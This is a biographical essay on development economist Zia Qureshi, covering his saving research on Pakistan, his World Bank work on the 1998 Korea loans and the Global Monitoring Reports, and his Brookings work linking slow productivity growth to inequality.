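# Zia Qureshi: from World Bank development economist to Brookings senior fellow

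## Education, the IMF and country work at the World Bank, 1972–2003

Zia Qureshi is a development economist and a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, DC. From 1981 to 2015 he worked at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and then the World Bank, where he wrote reports on the economies of borrowing countries, negotiated crisis loans to South Korea and led several of the two institutions' joint reports on global development. At Brookings he writes about technology, productivity, inequality and the governance of the world economy.

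The IMF lends to countries that are short of the foreign currency they need to pay for imports and debts, and it monitors economic policies. The World Bank finances development, and for most of its early history it did so through projects such as dams and roads. In 1980 it added the structural adjustment loan, which it pays out in return for agreed policy reforms rather than for a particular project. In a critical article, Multinational Monitor (1982) described this as a move into balance-of-payments lending, traditionally the IMF's field. It gave the example of South Korea, whose oil import bill had risen from $2.3 billion in 1978 to $6.2 billion in 1980. Qureshi later worked on several loans of this type, the largest of which also went to South Korea.

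| Years | Institution | Degree or post |
|---|---|---|
| 1972, 1975 | Punjab University, Lahore | BA (Honors); MA in economics |
| 1976 | National Engineering Services of Pakistan | Economist |
| 1977, 1980 | Oxford University | MPhil and DPhil in economics; also tutor, 1977–79 |
| 1981–86 | IMF | Adviser, then senior adviser, to an executive director |
| 1987–91 | World Bank | Economist for Malaysia, Papua New Guinea and the Pacific islands |
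| 1991–94 | World Bank | Senior economist, Indonesia |
| 1994–95 | World Bank | Principal economist, International Economics Department |
| 1995–98 | World Bank | Principal, then lead economist, Mexico |
| 1998–2000 | World Bank | Lead economist and program coordinator, Korea |
| 2000–03 | World Bank | Manager, then director, economic policy |
| 2003–05 | World Bank | Head of the Global Monitoring Secretariat |
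| 2005–06 | World Bank and IMF | Executive secretary of the Development Committee, their joint committee of ministers |
| 2006–11 | World Bank | Senior adviser to the chief economist |
| 2011–15 | World Bank | Director, strategy and operations, Development Economics |
| Since 2015 | Brookings Institution | Fellowships, currently senior fellow |

These dates come from *M. Zia Qureshi*, the 2024 CV on the Brookings website, which is Qureshi's own account. The shorter Brookings profile matches it almost everywhere. The pages titled *Zia Qureshi* at the World Bank and at Salzburg Global, a host of international policy meetings, also match it as far as they go. But such profiles usually rely on information from their subject, so they add little independent confirmation. The CV also labels each World Bank report "Lead Author" or "Contributing Author". Because teams write such reports and managers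 review them, the label identifies who ran the work but not whose ideas went into it.

### Research on saving in Pakistan

Qureshi went to Oxford as a Rhodes Scholar after his two degrees in Lahore. Oxford's library record independently confirms his doctorate. For his thesis, *Saving in Pakistan, 1950-77* (1980), he first had to produce the data. Earlier researchers had calculated the country's saving by subtracting foreign capital inflows from domestic investment, which gave a single total and didn't show who had saved it. Qureshi estimated saving separately for households and small businesses, for companies, and for government. For households he added up the financial and physical assets they had acquired, and for companies he used profit and loss accounts.

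With these figures, Qureshi (1981), in *Household Saving in Pakistan*, tested what made households save more in some years than in others. The paper covers 27 years, from 1950–51 to 1976–77, and leaves out the former East Pakistan. Its starting point is Milton Friedman's permanent income theory, which holds that people fit their spending to the income they have come to expect and save most of any surprise. The simplest version is

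S = a + bY<sub>P</sub> + cY<sub>T</sub>

where S is saving, Y<sub>P</sub> is expected ("permanent") income and Y<sub>T</sub> is the unexpected ("transitory") remainder. If the theory is right, c should be much larger than b. Taking expected income as the average of the current year and the two before it, Qureshi found that households saved about 8 percent of expected income at the margin and 51 percent of unexpected income. This fit the structure of the economy, since many households lived by farming and their incomes rose and fell with the weather. But the result depended on the measure. When he took expected income from a smooth growth trend, the two rates came out at 11 and 12 percent. He preferred the three-year average, which explained the data better.

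Qureshi's most important finding for policy was that a rise of one percentage point in the real deposit rate (the deposit rate minus inflation) was associated with an increase in total household saving of 1.5 percent to a little over 2 percent. About a fifth of that increase was direct investment in physical assets. He read this as support for the economist Ronald McKinnon, who had argued that small firms without access to credit must build up deposits before they can buy equipment, so a better return on deposits encourages both. Pakistan's authorities had kept bank rates low because they believed higher rates would only shift savings from one form to another. Qureshi advised letting interest rates move with inflation.

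The evidence for that advice is weaker than it first appears. When Qureshi replaced the real interest rate in his equations with inflation, he got nearly the same effect with the opposite sign, and nominal rates on their own had no significant effect. He noted the similarity and explained that officials changed nominal rates seldom and in small steps, so the real rate moved mainly because inflation did. The regressions show that households saved less when prices rose faster. It is reasonable to infer that they would have saved more after a deliberate rise in rates, but the regressions did not test this. Qureshi also conceded in a footnote that saving may itself affect growth, a feedback that his single equations could not separate out.

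In a second paper, *Determinants of Corporate Saving in Pakistan* (1983), Qureshi studied why companies keep some of their profits and pay out the rest. Applying multiple regression to yearly data on the country's non-financial companies, Qureshi found that many of the explanations that hold in industrial countries also held in Pakistan. In a later study of saving in Pakistan, Kazmi lists Qureshi's 1980 and 1983 publications among the important ones.

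### From the IMF to Jakarta and Mexico

By the time these papers appeared, Qureshi was at the IMF, working as an adviser to an executive director rather than as a staff economist. Member countries, singly or in groups, choose the executive directors, who sit on the IMF's board and vote on its loans and policies. Qureshi's director represented a group of Middle Eastern and North African countries that also included Pakistan. According to his CV, Qureshi prepared papers and statements for board meetings and counseled senior officials from those countries on dealing with the IMF. He worked on behalf of these member countries for about five years before joining the World Bank's staff.

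He moved to the World Bank in 1987 and first worked on small economies. Bank teams doing this work typically write country economic reports, in which they assess a country's finances and prospects and recommend policies to its government. According to his CV, he led four of these reports, three on Papua New Guinea and one on Kiribati, as well as the work on a structural adjustment loan to Papua New Guinea in 1990. His job title also covered Malaysia, but his publication list has no report on it.

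From 1991 to 1994 he lived in Jakarta and worked on Indonesia's budget and economic policy. He led a general country report, *Indonesia: Sustaining Development* (1993), and a study of fiscal decentralization, or how much taxing and spending power a central government should give provinces and districts. The CV also lists thirteen short policy notes for the Indonesian authorities, most of them about the next budget, including one titled *Is the Budget Stance Appropriate?* Such notes rarely reach the public, and without them an outsider cannot tell whether the government took the advice.

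Back in Washington, Qureshi led the 1995 edition of the Bank's flagship report on the world economic outlook, *Global Economic Prospects*, subtitled *Globalization – Opportunities and Challenges*. His team followed growth, trade, capital flows and debt, and he directed research on capital flows and new kinds of trade in services. It was his first work on the world economy as a whole, which became his main subject after 2003.

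Qureshi next led the Bank's economic work in Mexico, starting in 1995. The country had run into a currency crisis at the end of 1994, and its banks were in trouble. Several of his notes from these years deal with what the banking rescue would cost the budget. He also returned to the subject of his thesis with a two-volume study, *Mobilizing Savings for Growth* (1997), and worked on a 1996 loan meant to develop "contractual savings", the money people regularly put into pensions and insurance.

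### Korea, 1998–2000

Korea is the best-documented episode of Qureshi's country work because the World Bank has released loan agreements and some internal papers. The economy was still growing when the crisis hit, by 6 percent in the first three quarters of 1997, but the family-run conglomerates known as chaebols had borrowed heavily, and an unprecedented number were going bankrupt. According to the IMF's (1997) loan announcement, these failures left the banks with bad loans worth 7.5 percent of GDP, rating agencies downgraded Korea, and foreign credit dried up. The won lost half its value in the second half of the year and the government ran out of foreign reserves, according to *Broad-Based Capital Injections*, a case study by Yale's New Bagehot Project.

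The CV's figure of $55 billion for the "rescue package" matches the IMF's announcement, which lists $21 billion from the IMF, up to $10 billion from the World Bank, up to $4 billion from the Asian Development Bank and more than $20 billion from a group of governments. Other totals differ because of the governments' share. The World Bank's *Global Development Finance 1998* (1998) put the expected total at $57 billion and described the package as the largest ever, while the New Bagehot Project gives $58.35 billion. All of these totals are pledges, and the governments had agreed only to consider lending, as a "second line of defense" if things got worse.

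The World Bank's share began with an emergency loan of $3 billion in December 1997. Vines (1997) reported in *World Bank makes $3bn loan as South Korean won hits low* that the won fell almost 15 percent as the Bank released the money. Two structural adjustment loans of $2 billion each followed in March and October 1998, and Qureshi's CV lists him as lead author of the reports that presented them to the Bank's board.

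Korea and the Bank bargained hard over the first of these loans, according to a declassified memo in the Bank's archive folder *President Wolfensohn* (1998). Jean-Michel Severino, the Bank's vice president for East Asia, sent it to the Bank's president, James Wolfensohn, on March 12, 1998, with a copy to Qureshi. Korea had asked for $3 billion instead of $2 billion, and for the Bank's standard terms. The Bank refused the larger sum and wanted interest of one percentage point above LIBOR (the rate at which banks in London lent to each other), plus a one-time charge of 1.5 percent. Its finance staff argued that lending Korea up to $10 billion would increase the Bank's outstanding loans by about 10 percent, and that every $1 billion would require another $130–150 million in reserves. They also admitted that there was "little science" to the exact price. The Koreans called it arbitrary to charge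 one country special terms without a general policy. The United States, Britain and France backed the Bank's management, and Japan backed Korea. Severino advised a small concession on interest, "if only as a face saver". The second loan, in October, carried a lower margin of three-quarters of a percentage point but the same 1.5 percent charge.

The reforms themselves had caused less trouble. Severino reported that Korea had already taken every step the first loan required, including changes to its bankruptcy laws and stronger accounting and auditing. For the second loan, the World Bank's *Loan Agreement (Second Structural Adjustment Loan)* (1998) spells out the conditions. Korea could draw the first $1 billion at once. For the second it had to satisfy the Bank on twelve points, among them:

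- progress towards selling majority stakes in two commercial banks, Korea First Bank and Seoul Bank;
- rules under which the state agency that bought up bad loans would sell most of them within three years;
- accounting and auditing standards in line with international practice;
- new laws against cartels and for more competition;
- a more flexible labor market;
- money in the 1999 budget for public works jobs and for income support for the unemployed poor.

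Some of these conditions were easy to check, such as the passage of a law. Others required only "progress, satisfactory to the Bank", which left much to the judgment of the team Qureshi led. If the Bank found the results unsatisfactory, Korea had 90 days to correct them before the Bank could cancel the rest of the loan.

The CV also says that Qureshi led negotiations for "the largest loans in Bank history". Taken literally, this is wrong for the two loans it credits to him, because the emergency loan of December 1997, made before his Korea post, was 50% larger than either, as the World Bank's *Loan Agreement (Economic Reconstruction Loan)* (1997) confirms. The claim fits the lending as a whole better. The three loans totaled $7 billion within ten months, and the Bank's own finance staff called the Korea program "unprecedented".

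Korea had a very bad year and then recovered quickly. Lee (2011), Korea's finance minister from March 1998 to May 1999, describes in *The Korean Financial Crisis of 1997* a period when more than 100 companies went bankrupt on an average day and the number of laid-off workers rose from 500,000 to over 1.2 million within months. But by the end of 1998 foreign reserves were approaching $50 billion, and in January 1999 Korea began to repay the IMF, according to the Congressional Research Service's *South Korea's Economic Prospects*. The World Bank judged both of its loans satisfactory. Its completion report on the first, *Korea* (1999), credits the loan with setting up a framework for reforming finance, companies and social programs.

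It is hard to say how much the World Bank's loans contributed to the recovery. IMF money, an agreement by foreign banks to reschedule Korea's debts and a large trade surplus arrived in the same months, and the completion reports are the Bank's assessments of its own work. *From Crisis to Recovery in Korea*, a 2001 IMF staff paper by Kang, Liang and colleagues, also credits the reforms with making the economy more open, but the IMF was a lender too. Lee is more reserved about the reforms than either institution. He writes that accounting irregularities persisted after Korea had adopted international standards and that labor relations remained full of conflict. The second loan had targeted both areas. Qureshi and Yoon Je Cho called Korea a success story in the title of their 2003 paper, *Crisis, Reform, and Recovery in Korea: Lessons from a Success Story*.

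In 2000 he moved from work on individual countries to the Bank's central economic policy group, first as manager and then as director. The group worked on growth, public debt and the handling of economic shocks. Qureshi reviewed the strategies and loans that country teams proposed, having spent thirteen years preparing such proposals himself. His CV dates the end of this job to 2003, and his Brookings profile to 2002. The difference is probably only weeks, since the CV dates his next post, as head of the secretariat for the new Global Monitoring Reports, from January 2003.

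## Global Monitoring Reports and the chief economist's office, 2003–2015

In September 2000, 189 countries signed the United Nations' Millennium Declaration, which led to the eight Millennium Development Goals (MDGs). Each goal had targets. By 2015, governments were to cut the share of people living on less than $1 a day by half and the death rate of children under five by two-thirds, both from 1990 levels. They were also to see every child through primary school and begin to reverse the spread of HIV/AIDS and malaria.

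At a UN conference in Monterrey, Mexico, in March 2002, developing countries promised better policies and less corruption, and rich countries promised more aid and more open markets. The ministers on the Development Committee, which advises the World Bank and the IMF, then asked the two institutions to check every year whether both sides were keeping their promises. Shengman Zhang, a managing director of the World Bank, called the resulting report "an accountability framework" in the IMF's press release (2004).

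Qureshi worked on this system from the start. According to his CV, he led the two 2003 papers that set out the plan for the committee, as head of the Global Monitoring Secretariat. He then led the reports for 2004, 2005, 2008 and 2009. The two institutions publicly credited him as lead author on the first three, while the credit for 2009 comes from his CV.

Many other people worked on these reports. In 2005 the core team had eleven members besides Qureshi, seven from the World Bank and four from the IMF, and about 80 more staff contributed. The boards of both institutions discussed the draft, though the front matter includes a notice that the conclusions do not necessarily reflect the views of the boards or of member governments. The views in these reports are therefore not necessarily Qureshi's own, and his signed articles are better evidence of what he thought.

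### The first two reports

The World Bank and IMF's *Global Monitoring Report 2004* assessed whether governments and international lenders were keeping the promises they made at Monterrey, and whether that would be enough. It tracked MDG statistics such as poverty rates and child deaths. It measured developing countries' policies using the World Bank's annual ratings, which run from 1 to 6 and cover economic management, social policy and public administration. For rich countries, it measured aid and trade barriers.

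Their main finding was that most developing countries would miss most of the goals. The world would probably halve poverty, largely because of progress in China and India, but in sub-Saharan Africa only eight countries, with about 15 percent of the region's people, were likely to do so. The outlook for health was worse, with only 15 to 20 percent of developing countries on course to meet the goals for child and maternal deaths.

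Qureshi and James Boughton of the IMF summarized the report in an article for the IMF's magazine *Finance & Development* (2004). They wanted African countries to double their growth rate and donors to give much more. Rich countries gave about $58 billion in 2002 and had promised to add $18.6 billion by 2006. Boughton and Qureshi thought developing countries could put at least $30 billion more to good use, rising to $50 billion or more as their policies improved. They also urged rich countries to cut farm protection, which was more than seven times as high as protection for manufacturing. They estimated that a good result in the Doha Round of world trade talks could lift 140 million people out of poverty. They wrote that missing the goals for lack of sound policies or of "relatively modest sums" would be "truly inexcusable".

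The team used the policy ratings to show that policies had improved in every region over five years. But World Bank staff give the ratings, and a country scores well by doing roughly what the Bank recommends. The ratings are therefore a poor test of whether reforms work, though they are a reasonable record of reform as the Bank understands it. Qureshi knew them well because he had reviewed the country teams' ratings in his previous job.

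The World Bank and IMF's *Global Monitoring Report 2005* (2005) focused on how to speed up progress toward the Millennium Development Goals, above all in sub-Saharan Africa, which was off track on every goal. The team added surveys of businesses and figures on roads, power and government spending. By the report's figures, 59 percent of African children finished primary school in 2003, and at the current pace the region would not reach 100 percent until 2061.

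They proposed a five-point agenda of national strategies, growth led by private business, better schools and clinics, freer trade and more aid. African economies would have to grow by about 7 percent a year, almost twice as fast as they were growing, and infrastructure spending would have to double to more than 9 percent of GDP. They also called on donors to at least double their aid within five years.

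The team wanted more aid but rejected a popular argument for it. The economist Jeffrey Sachs and others held that much of Africa was in a "poverty trap", in which people too poor to save cannot invest and so stay poor, and that only a large injection of outside money could end it. Qureshi's team found no systematic evidence for this. In household data from Hungary and Russia, families that lost income showed no sign of getting stuck below some threshold. The team also cited Congo, where large oil revenues over nearly ten years from the late 1970s had done little or nothing for living standards.

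Neither example settles the matter, because Hungary and Russia are much richer than the countries in question, and donors can attach conditions to aid that nobody attaches to oil money. But the team also had broader grounds. It accepted that persistent poverty fits the theory, but concluded that studies of whole economies and of households mostly fail to support it, and that there is little sign of the saving and productivity patterns that would create such a trap. The doubts about relying on aid seem to have been Qureshi's own. Later in 2005, he and Andrew Berg of the IMF published an article subtitled *A Big Push in Aid is not the Sole Answer*.

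### How one projection turned out

The poverty projections are the easiest part of the reports to check. The figures below show the percentage of people living on less than $1 a day, with projections from the 2004 article and the 2005 report.

| Region | 1990 | Goal for 2015 | Projected in 2004 | Projected in 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Asia and Pacific | 29.6 | 14.8 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| South Asia | 41.3 | 20.7 | 16.4 | 12.8 |
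| Latin America and Caribbean | 11.3 | 5.7 | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 44.6 | 22.3 | 42.3 | 38.4 |

In 2005, the team expected 38.4 percent of people in sub-Saharan Africa to be living in extreme poverty in 2015. In 2018, the World Bank estimated the 2015 figure at about 41 percent. The two figures are not directly comparable because the Bank had changed its poverty line in the meantime, to $1.90 a day at 2011 prices. Under the new line, the rate for 1990 was about 54 percent instead of 44.6.

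The size of the fall is a fairer comparison. The team projected that the poverty rate would drop by about 14 percent from its 1990 level, and on the new poverty line it dropped by about 24 percent. They were right that the region would fall far short of halving poverty, but probably too pessimistic about how far short. Even this comparison is rough, because the two lines cover different groups of people, whose incomes may have grown at different rates.

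One region's result is also weak evidence about the method, because errors in the projection's two inputs can cancel out. The projection depended on a forecast that income per person in sub-Saharan Africa would grow by 1.7 percent a year between 2005 and 2015, and on how strongly growth reduces poverty. Growth and poverty reduction were only loosely related in the team's own data on past growth. Across a large sample of developing countries, an extra percentage point of annual growth went with a poverty rate that fell about 1.15 percent a year faster, but growth accounted for only about half of the differences between countries in how fast poverty fell. The projections were also sensitive to new information. The one for Africa fell by almost four percentage points between 2004 and 2005, although the latest measured poverty rate, for 2001, had hardly changed.

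The reports were also meant to change the outcome. Their warning described what would happen "on current trends", that is, if nobody acted, so a good result in 2015 would not have proved it wrong.

Some critics objected to the goals themselves. William Easterly, an economist at New York University, argued in a 2007 Brookings paper that they were unfair to Africa. He pointed out that halving the poverty rate takes more growth where people are poorest, so an African country could do as well as others and still count as a failure. Qureshi's team had made a similar point in 2005, when they found that poverty in Africa responded weakly to growth, which they attributed to low incomes and high inequality. In 2008 they added that the region's shortfalls in health and education partly reflected its low starting point. But their task was to monitor goals that governments had already adopted, and they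 kept rating countries "on track" or "off track" against the same targets.

The Global Monitoring Reports acknowledged that some of their data were poor. The 2004 report called for better development statistics, but the 2008 report still could not determine with confidence whether malaria was becoming more or less common.

### The environment and the financial crisis

By 2008, half the time for meeting the Millennium Development Goals had passed. The World Bank and IMF's *Global Monitoring Report 2008* reviewed progress and examined how development and the environment affect each other. It added measures of pollution, deforestation and greenhouse gas emissions to the usual statistics, along with "adjusted net savings", which corrects a country's saving for, among other things, the natural resources it uses up. That correction matters most in low-income countries, where natural resources made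 up more than 40 percent of national wealth, compared with 5 percent in rich countries.

The world was still on course to halve extreme poverty. The number of people living on less than $1 a day had fallen by 278 million between 1990 and 2004, but by only 32 million outside China. About 75 million children of primary school age were not in school. The team called malnutrition the "forgotten MDG".

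The team stressed that the damage from climate change was unequal. In the 1990s, climate-related disasters affected about 200 million people a year in developing countries and about 1 million in developed ones. The team advised that for poor countries "the best way to adapt is to develop", with more varied economies, better infrastructure and stronger health systems. They wanted rich countries to help pay for low-carbon growth without taking the money from other aid. They saw development and environmental protection as complementary in the long run, but conceded that the two could look like trade-offs in the short term. They also wanted poor countries to grow by at least 7 percent a year, which in many places would mean burning more fossil fuel for some time.

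The rest of the six-point agenda was close to that of 2005. The team again asked for growth, better social services, more aid and a Doha agreement, but moved the target date for the agreement from 2006 to the end of 2008.

They also discussed the trouble in financial markets, but thought its effects on developing countries had been "relatively contained" so far. They expected these economies to grow by 6.7 percent in 2008. A year later they were writing about a global recession. The title of the 2009 report, *A Development Emergency*, came from a phrase that world leaders had used at Davos in January 2008, before the worst of the crisis, to describe slow progress on the MDGs.

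The IMF's *Global Monitoring Report, 2009* (2009) covers the crisis's effects on growth, poverty and the other goals, and how governments should respond, with a special focus on private business. For poor countries, the crisis was the third shock in a row, after jumps in food and fuel prices. According to the IMF's press release (2009), most of the eight goals were now unlikely to be met, including those on hunger, education, and child and maternal deaths. Halving extreme poverty by 2015 was still possible.

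Because the crisis had begun in the financial markets of rich countries, the team recommended that those countries first stabilize their markets and fight the recession, according to the summary of the World Bank and IMF's *Global Monitoring Report 2009* (2009). At the same time, developing countries needed help to restore growth and protect the poor. At the report's launch, the World Bank's chief economist, Justin Lin, called for urgent funding for social safety nets, infrastructure and small businesses, according to the World Bank's *Global Monitoring Report 2009 Released* (2009).

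### The Development Committee and the chief economist's office

Between the second and third of these reports, Qureshi changed jobs twice. From June 2005 to March 2006 he was executive secretary of the Development Committee, for which he had been lead author of several papers since 2003. According to his CV, he managed the agenda, had the papers ready for the ministers and led the drafting of the communiqué, the joint statement they issue after a meeting. He also advised the committee's chairmen, the finance ministers of South Africa and then Colombia. The committee's business in those months included debt relief for poor countries, money for clean energy and how much say developing countries should have in the World Bank and the IMF. The ministers made the decisions, but preparing the agenda and the first draft can influence what they discuss.

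In April 2006 he moved to Development Economics (DEC), the World Bank's research and data arm, as senior adviser to the chief economist. He advised on the world economy and, once the financial crisis began, on how to respond to it. He also managed three units. One reviewed country strategies, loans and policy papers proposed by other parts of the Bank, which was similar to his work before 2003. The others were the global monitoring unit and the Development Impact Evaluation unit (DIME).

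An impact evaluation measures a program's effect by comparing people who took part with similar people who did not. The monitoring reports could not measure such effects. In the 2005 report, Qureshi's team noted that Guinea's primary schools had barely 40 girls for every 100 boys in 1990, and projected that the number would reach 88 in 2005. They thought gains like this came from some combination of measures, such as lower fees, shorter walks to school and separate latrines. National statistics cannot show which of these made the difference, but a trial can test one of them by introducing it in some schools and not in others.

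DIME supported impact evaluations across the World Bank, and Qureshi describes it in his CV as the largest such program in the world. He managed the unit, but his CV lists no impact evaluations among his own publications.

In November 2011 he became DEC's director of strategy and operations. He kept the review unit and DIME, took on the communications unit, and coordinated strategy and operations across the department. He wrote DEC's strategy and business plan and took it to the Bank's board, represented the department in senior meetings on lending, and stood in for the chief economist. He also oversaw several of the Bank's main publications. It was the most senior post of his World Bank career, and much of it was management. He still wrote, but now mostly for the G20, the forum of major advanced and emerging economies.

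### Reports for the G20

After the financial crisis, the G20 governments set up the Mutual Assessment Process, in which they agreed to examine one another's economic policies to see whether their national plans would together produce steady global growth. Qureshi led the World Bank's part of this work, according to his World Bank profile. His CV lists ten reports for the G20 between June 2010 and September 2014, nine as lead author and one, written with the IMF and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), as co-lead author.

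The titles reflect the G20's changing concerns. The reports for the 2010 summits in Toronto and Seoul dealt with development and growth in poorer countries. *Rebalancing, Growth, and Development* followed in 2011, with "rebalancing" meaning the reduction of some countries' large trade surpluses and others' deficits. By 2012 the subject was how to restore growth and keep it going.

In 2013 Qureshi led two reports with the OECD on structural reforms, which are changes to the basic rules of an economy, for example on hiring, competition or taxes. The first was an "accountability assessment" of the reforms G20 members had promised at their summit in Los Cabos, Mexico, and was similar to his earlier work on the MDGs. In 2014 he assessed the growth strategies of the G20's emerging economies in a preliminary report in June and a fuller one in September.

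Qureshi also wrote a research paper on those economies with Jose Luis Diaz Sanchez and Aristomene Varoudakis. The economies had grown fast before the crisis and more slowly after it, and the three examined the role structural reforms could play. The World Bank issued the paper in November 2014 as Policy Research Working Paper 7107. They published an article on the same subject in the *Global Journal of Emerging Market Economies* in May 2015, three months before Qureshi left the Bank.

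## Brookings research on technology, productivity and inequality, from 2015

At Brookings, Qureshi joined the Global Economy and Development program. His CV on the Brookings website lists three titles he has held since then (nonresident senior fellow, visiting fellow and senior fellow), without dates. He signed a paper as a nonresident senior fellow in August 2016. He probably still held that title in July 2018, because his Project Syndicate author page uses it and the latest column there is from that month. He signed another paper as a visiting fellow in February 2021 and was a senior fellow by 2024.

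His first project at Brookings was on sustainable infrastructure. He argued that poor countries could close their infrastructure gap while limiting climate change, and in December 2016 he published a report on the subject with Nicholas Stern and three others.

By then he had started studying why productivity growth slowed while digital technology boomed, and whether the slowdown was related to rising inequality. This work has taken up most of his time at Brookings, which attributes the conclusions of its publications solely to their authors.

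### Is the slowdown real?

In August 2016 Qureshi published four briefs, two on productivity and two on inequality. He wrote two of them with Kemal Derviş, who headed the program. The two productivity briefs were part of a joint project with the Chumir Foundation for Ethics in Leadership.

In the United States, output per hour in the business sector grew by 3.2 percent a year from 1995 to 2004, but by only 1.4 percent a year from 2004 to 2014. Some economists suspected that the statistics were wrong. Official figures may miss improvements in the quality of computers and phones, and they leave out most of the value of free services such as Google searches. In *The Productivity Slump*, Derviş and Qureshi (2016) agreed that the figures miss a good deal, but concluded that this explains only a small part of the slowdown.

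Derviş and Qureshi relied on two studies. Chad Syverson had calculated that the slowdown cost the US economy about $2.7 trillion in output. Productivity in the digital industries, which made up less than 8 percent of the economy in 2004, would have had to rise by 363 percent in 11 years for hidden gains there to account for all of the missing output. David Byrne and two colleagues found that measurement errors had mattered even more before 2004. Such errors can explain a slowdown only if they get worse, and correcting for them made the slowdown look slightly larger. Derviş and Qureshi conceded that digital technology might be producing unmeasured gains in schools and hospitals.

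Economists also disagreed about how long the slowdown, if real, would last. Pessimists such as Robert Gordon thought that digital inventions matter less than electricity or the combustion engine did. Optimists such as Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee expected large gains after a delay, once companies had reorganized around the new tools. Qureshi (2016), in *The Productivity Outlook*, took a position between them that he called "contingent optimism". In data on individual firms, the most productive companies had kept improving while most others had barely improved. He concluded that the main problem was the slow spread of technology from the first group to the second, and that policy could help address it. But he also noted that productivity growth had recently weakened at the leading firms too, which supports the pessimists' view.

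### Productive equity

The joint project ended with a book-length report, *Productive Equity* (Bell, Derviş and colleagues, 2019). According to the report, Joel Bell and Derviş conceived the project and designed the research, and Qureshi led it. Qureshi also wrote the chapters on inequality and on national policy, and co-wrote the overview with Derviş. Dany Bahar and Karim Foda wrote the three chapters on trends in growth and productivity. Qureshi had already used the title phrase in a 2017 commentary, *Productive equity and why it matters to the G20*.

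Economists had usually studied slow productivity growth and rising inequality separately. The report's main claim is that they share important causes, so some reforms would help with both. This goes against the economist Arthur Okun's well-known 1975 argument that there is a "big tradeoff" between equality and efficiency. In a June 2019 commentary, *Harnessing technology for more robust and inclusive growth*, Qureshi called the choice between growth and equity a "false dichotomy". In the report's overview, he and Derviş made the more cautious claim that a combined set of policies would allow trade-offs "to be mitigated", which implies that some remain.

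They also used weak competition to explain why companies invested little even though borrowing was cheap and profits were high. A company with few rivals can earn more by charging high prices for what it already sells, and has less reason to buy new equipment. Low investment also slows the spread of new technology, which often comes built into equipment.

*Productive equity*, a summary on the Brookings website, calls weak competition the dominant cause of both problems, while Qureshi and Derviş called it "one important reason".

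### The argument in the 2021 working paper

The most complete short version of Qureshi's argument is *Technology, growth, and inequality* (2021), a paper he wrote for a project of the Korea Development Institute, a government think tank. The paper combines the results of several dozen studies by other economists into a single explanation, without new data or experiments. The individual findings are therefore only as reliable as those studies, and the explanation that connects them is mostly Qureshi's.

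The argument begins with firms. Software is expensive to write but cheap to copy, a platform becomes more useful as more people join it, and a company with many customers collects data that helps it win more. These conditions favor the firms that get ahead first. A small number of large firms have therefore captured most of the gains from digital technology, especially in the industries that use it most.

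Qureshi gave several reasons why other firms have been so slow to copy the leaders and catch up, as they would in a competitive market. Leading companies buy potential rivals, and regulators have seldom stopped them. Facebook, for example, acquired more than 70 companies in about 15 years, including Instagram and WhatsApp. Large firms also hold a growing share of US patents and use them to keep knowledge from spreading. Smaller firms often cannot find people with the skills to use the new tools, because those people increasingly work for the leaders.

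Something similar happened to workers. Computers and robots took over routine tasks, such as clerical and repetitive factory work, which had provided many middle-wage jobs. Demand grew for managers and technical professionals, and for some low-paid work that is hard to automate, such as personal care. Education did not keep up with the demand for skills. In the United States, growth in years of schooling slowed around the 1980s, just as that demand began to rise. The resulting shortage raised the pay of skilled workers and held back firms that could not hire them.

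These are the main figures in the paper. OECD countries belong to a group of mostly rich economies, and "rents" are profits above what a competitive market would allow.

| Measure | Where | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor productivity, top 5 percent of firms in each industry | OECD countries | 15 years from 2000 | Up about 45 percent |
| Labor productivity, all other firms | OECD countries | 15 years from 2000 | Up well under 10 percent |
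| Markup over marginal cost, listed companies | United States | 1980–2016 | Nearly tripled |
| Rents as a share of national income | United States | Roughly the same period | From almost nothing to about one-fifth |
| Middle-skill jobs as a share of employment | OECD countries | Two decades from the mid-1990s | Down about 9.5 percentage points |
| Labor productivity | United States | Mid-1970s to mid-2010s | Up about 75 percent |
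| Average pay, after inflation | United States | Mid-1970s to mid-2010s | Up about 50 percent |
| Pay of the median worker, after inflation | United States | Mid-1970s to mid-2010s | Up less than 15 percent |
| Labor's share of nonfarm business income | United States | About 2000 to 2015 | From the mid-60s to the mid-50s, in percent |

National productivity is an average across all firms, so its growth can slow when most firms stagnate, even if the best ones do well. The leading firms share some of their extra profit with their staff, which widens pay gaps between companies. They also need fewer workers relative to their earnings, so more income goes to shareholders, who are already richer than average. Qureshi's example was Apple, the largest US company in 2017. Its market value was forty times that of AT&T, the largest in 1962, but it had only a fifth as many employees. He gave globalization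 a smaller role than technology. According to an IMF study he cited, technology explains about half of the fall in labor's share of income in advanced economies, and global integration about a quarter.

The best evidence that the two problems are connected comes from comparing industries in OECD countries. In industries where competition is weaker, technology spreads more slowly, the gaps between firms are wider and productivity grows less. But such comparisons can't easily rule out that some other feature of an industry causes all three.

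The shared causes may explain what happened after about 2004, but by then inequality had been growing for two decades without a lasting slowdown in US productivity. By Qureshi's figures, the top 10 percent's share of US national income rose from 35 percent in the early 1980s to 47 percent. His chart shows it rising in the late 1990s too, when productivity growth was speeding up.

### What he would change

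Most of Qureshi's proposals are meant to change how markets distribute income in the first place, which he called "predistribution", though he also wanted stronger taxes on income and wealth. They fall into five areas: competition, innovation, digital infrastructure, education and social protection.

Qureshi wanted tougher control of mergers, including those between companies that do not compete directly, and rules on who may use the data that large platforms collect. He also questioned why every invention should get the same patent protection. He argued that a long patent makes sense for a drug that takes years of expensive testing, but less so for software, which developers write quickly by building on earlier software. He wanted governments to spend more on research, since US public spending on it had fallen from 1.2 percent of GDP in the early 1980s to about half that. He suggested that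 the state might take shares in companies that profit from research it paid for, though he admitted the idea was controversial.

People change jobs more often than they used to, so Qureshi recommended accounts in which workers build up a right to training that they keep when they move to another employer. France and Singapore have introduced such accounts. He thought pensions and health benefits should be portable too. He also wanted public money for broadband and other digital infrastructure, especially in developing countries.

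The paper lists directions for reform but doesn't estimate what they would cost or how much they would raise productivity. A government would need other research to decide which to try first.

### Monopoly or efficiency?

The big firms may just be better. If customers move to a company because it offers lower prices or better products, the market becomes more concentrated even though competition is working as it should. Sablik and Trachter (2019) therefore warned in *Are Markets Becoming Less Competitive?*, written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, that concentration does not necessarily mean market power.

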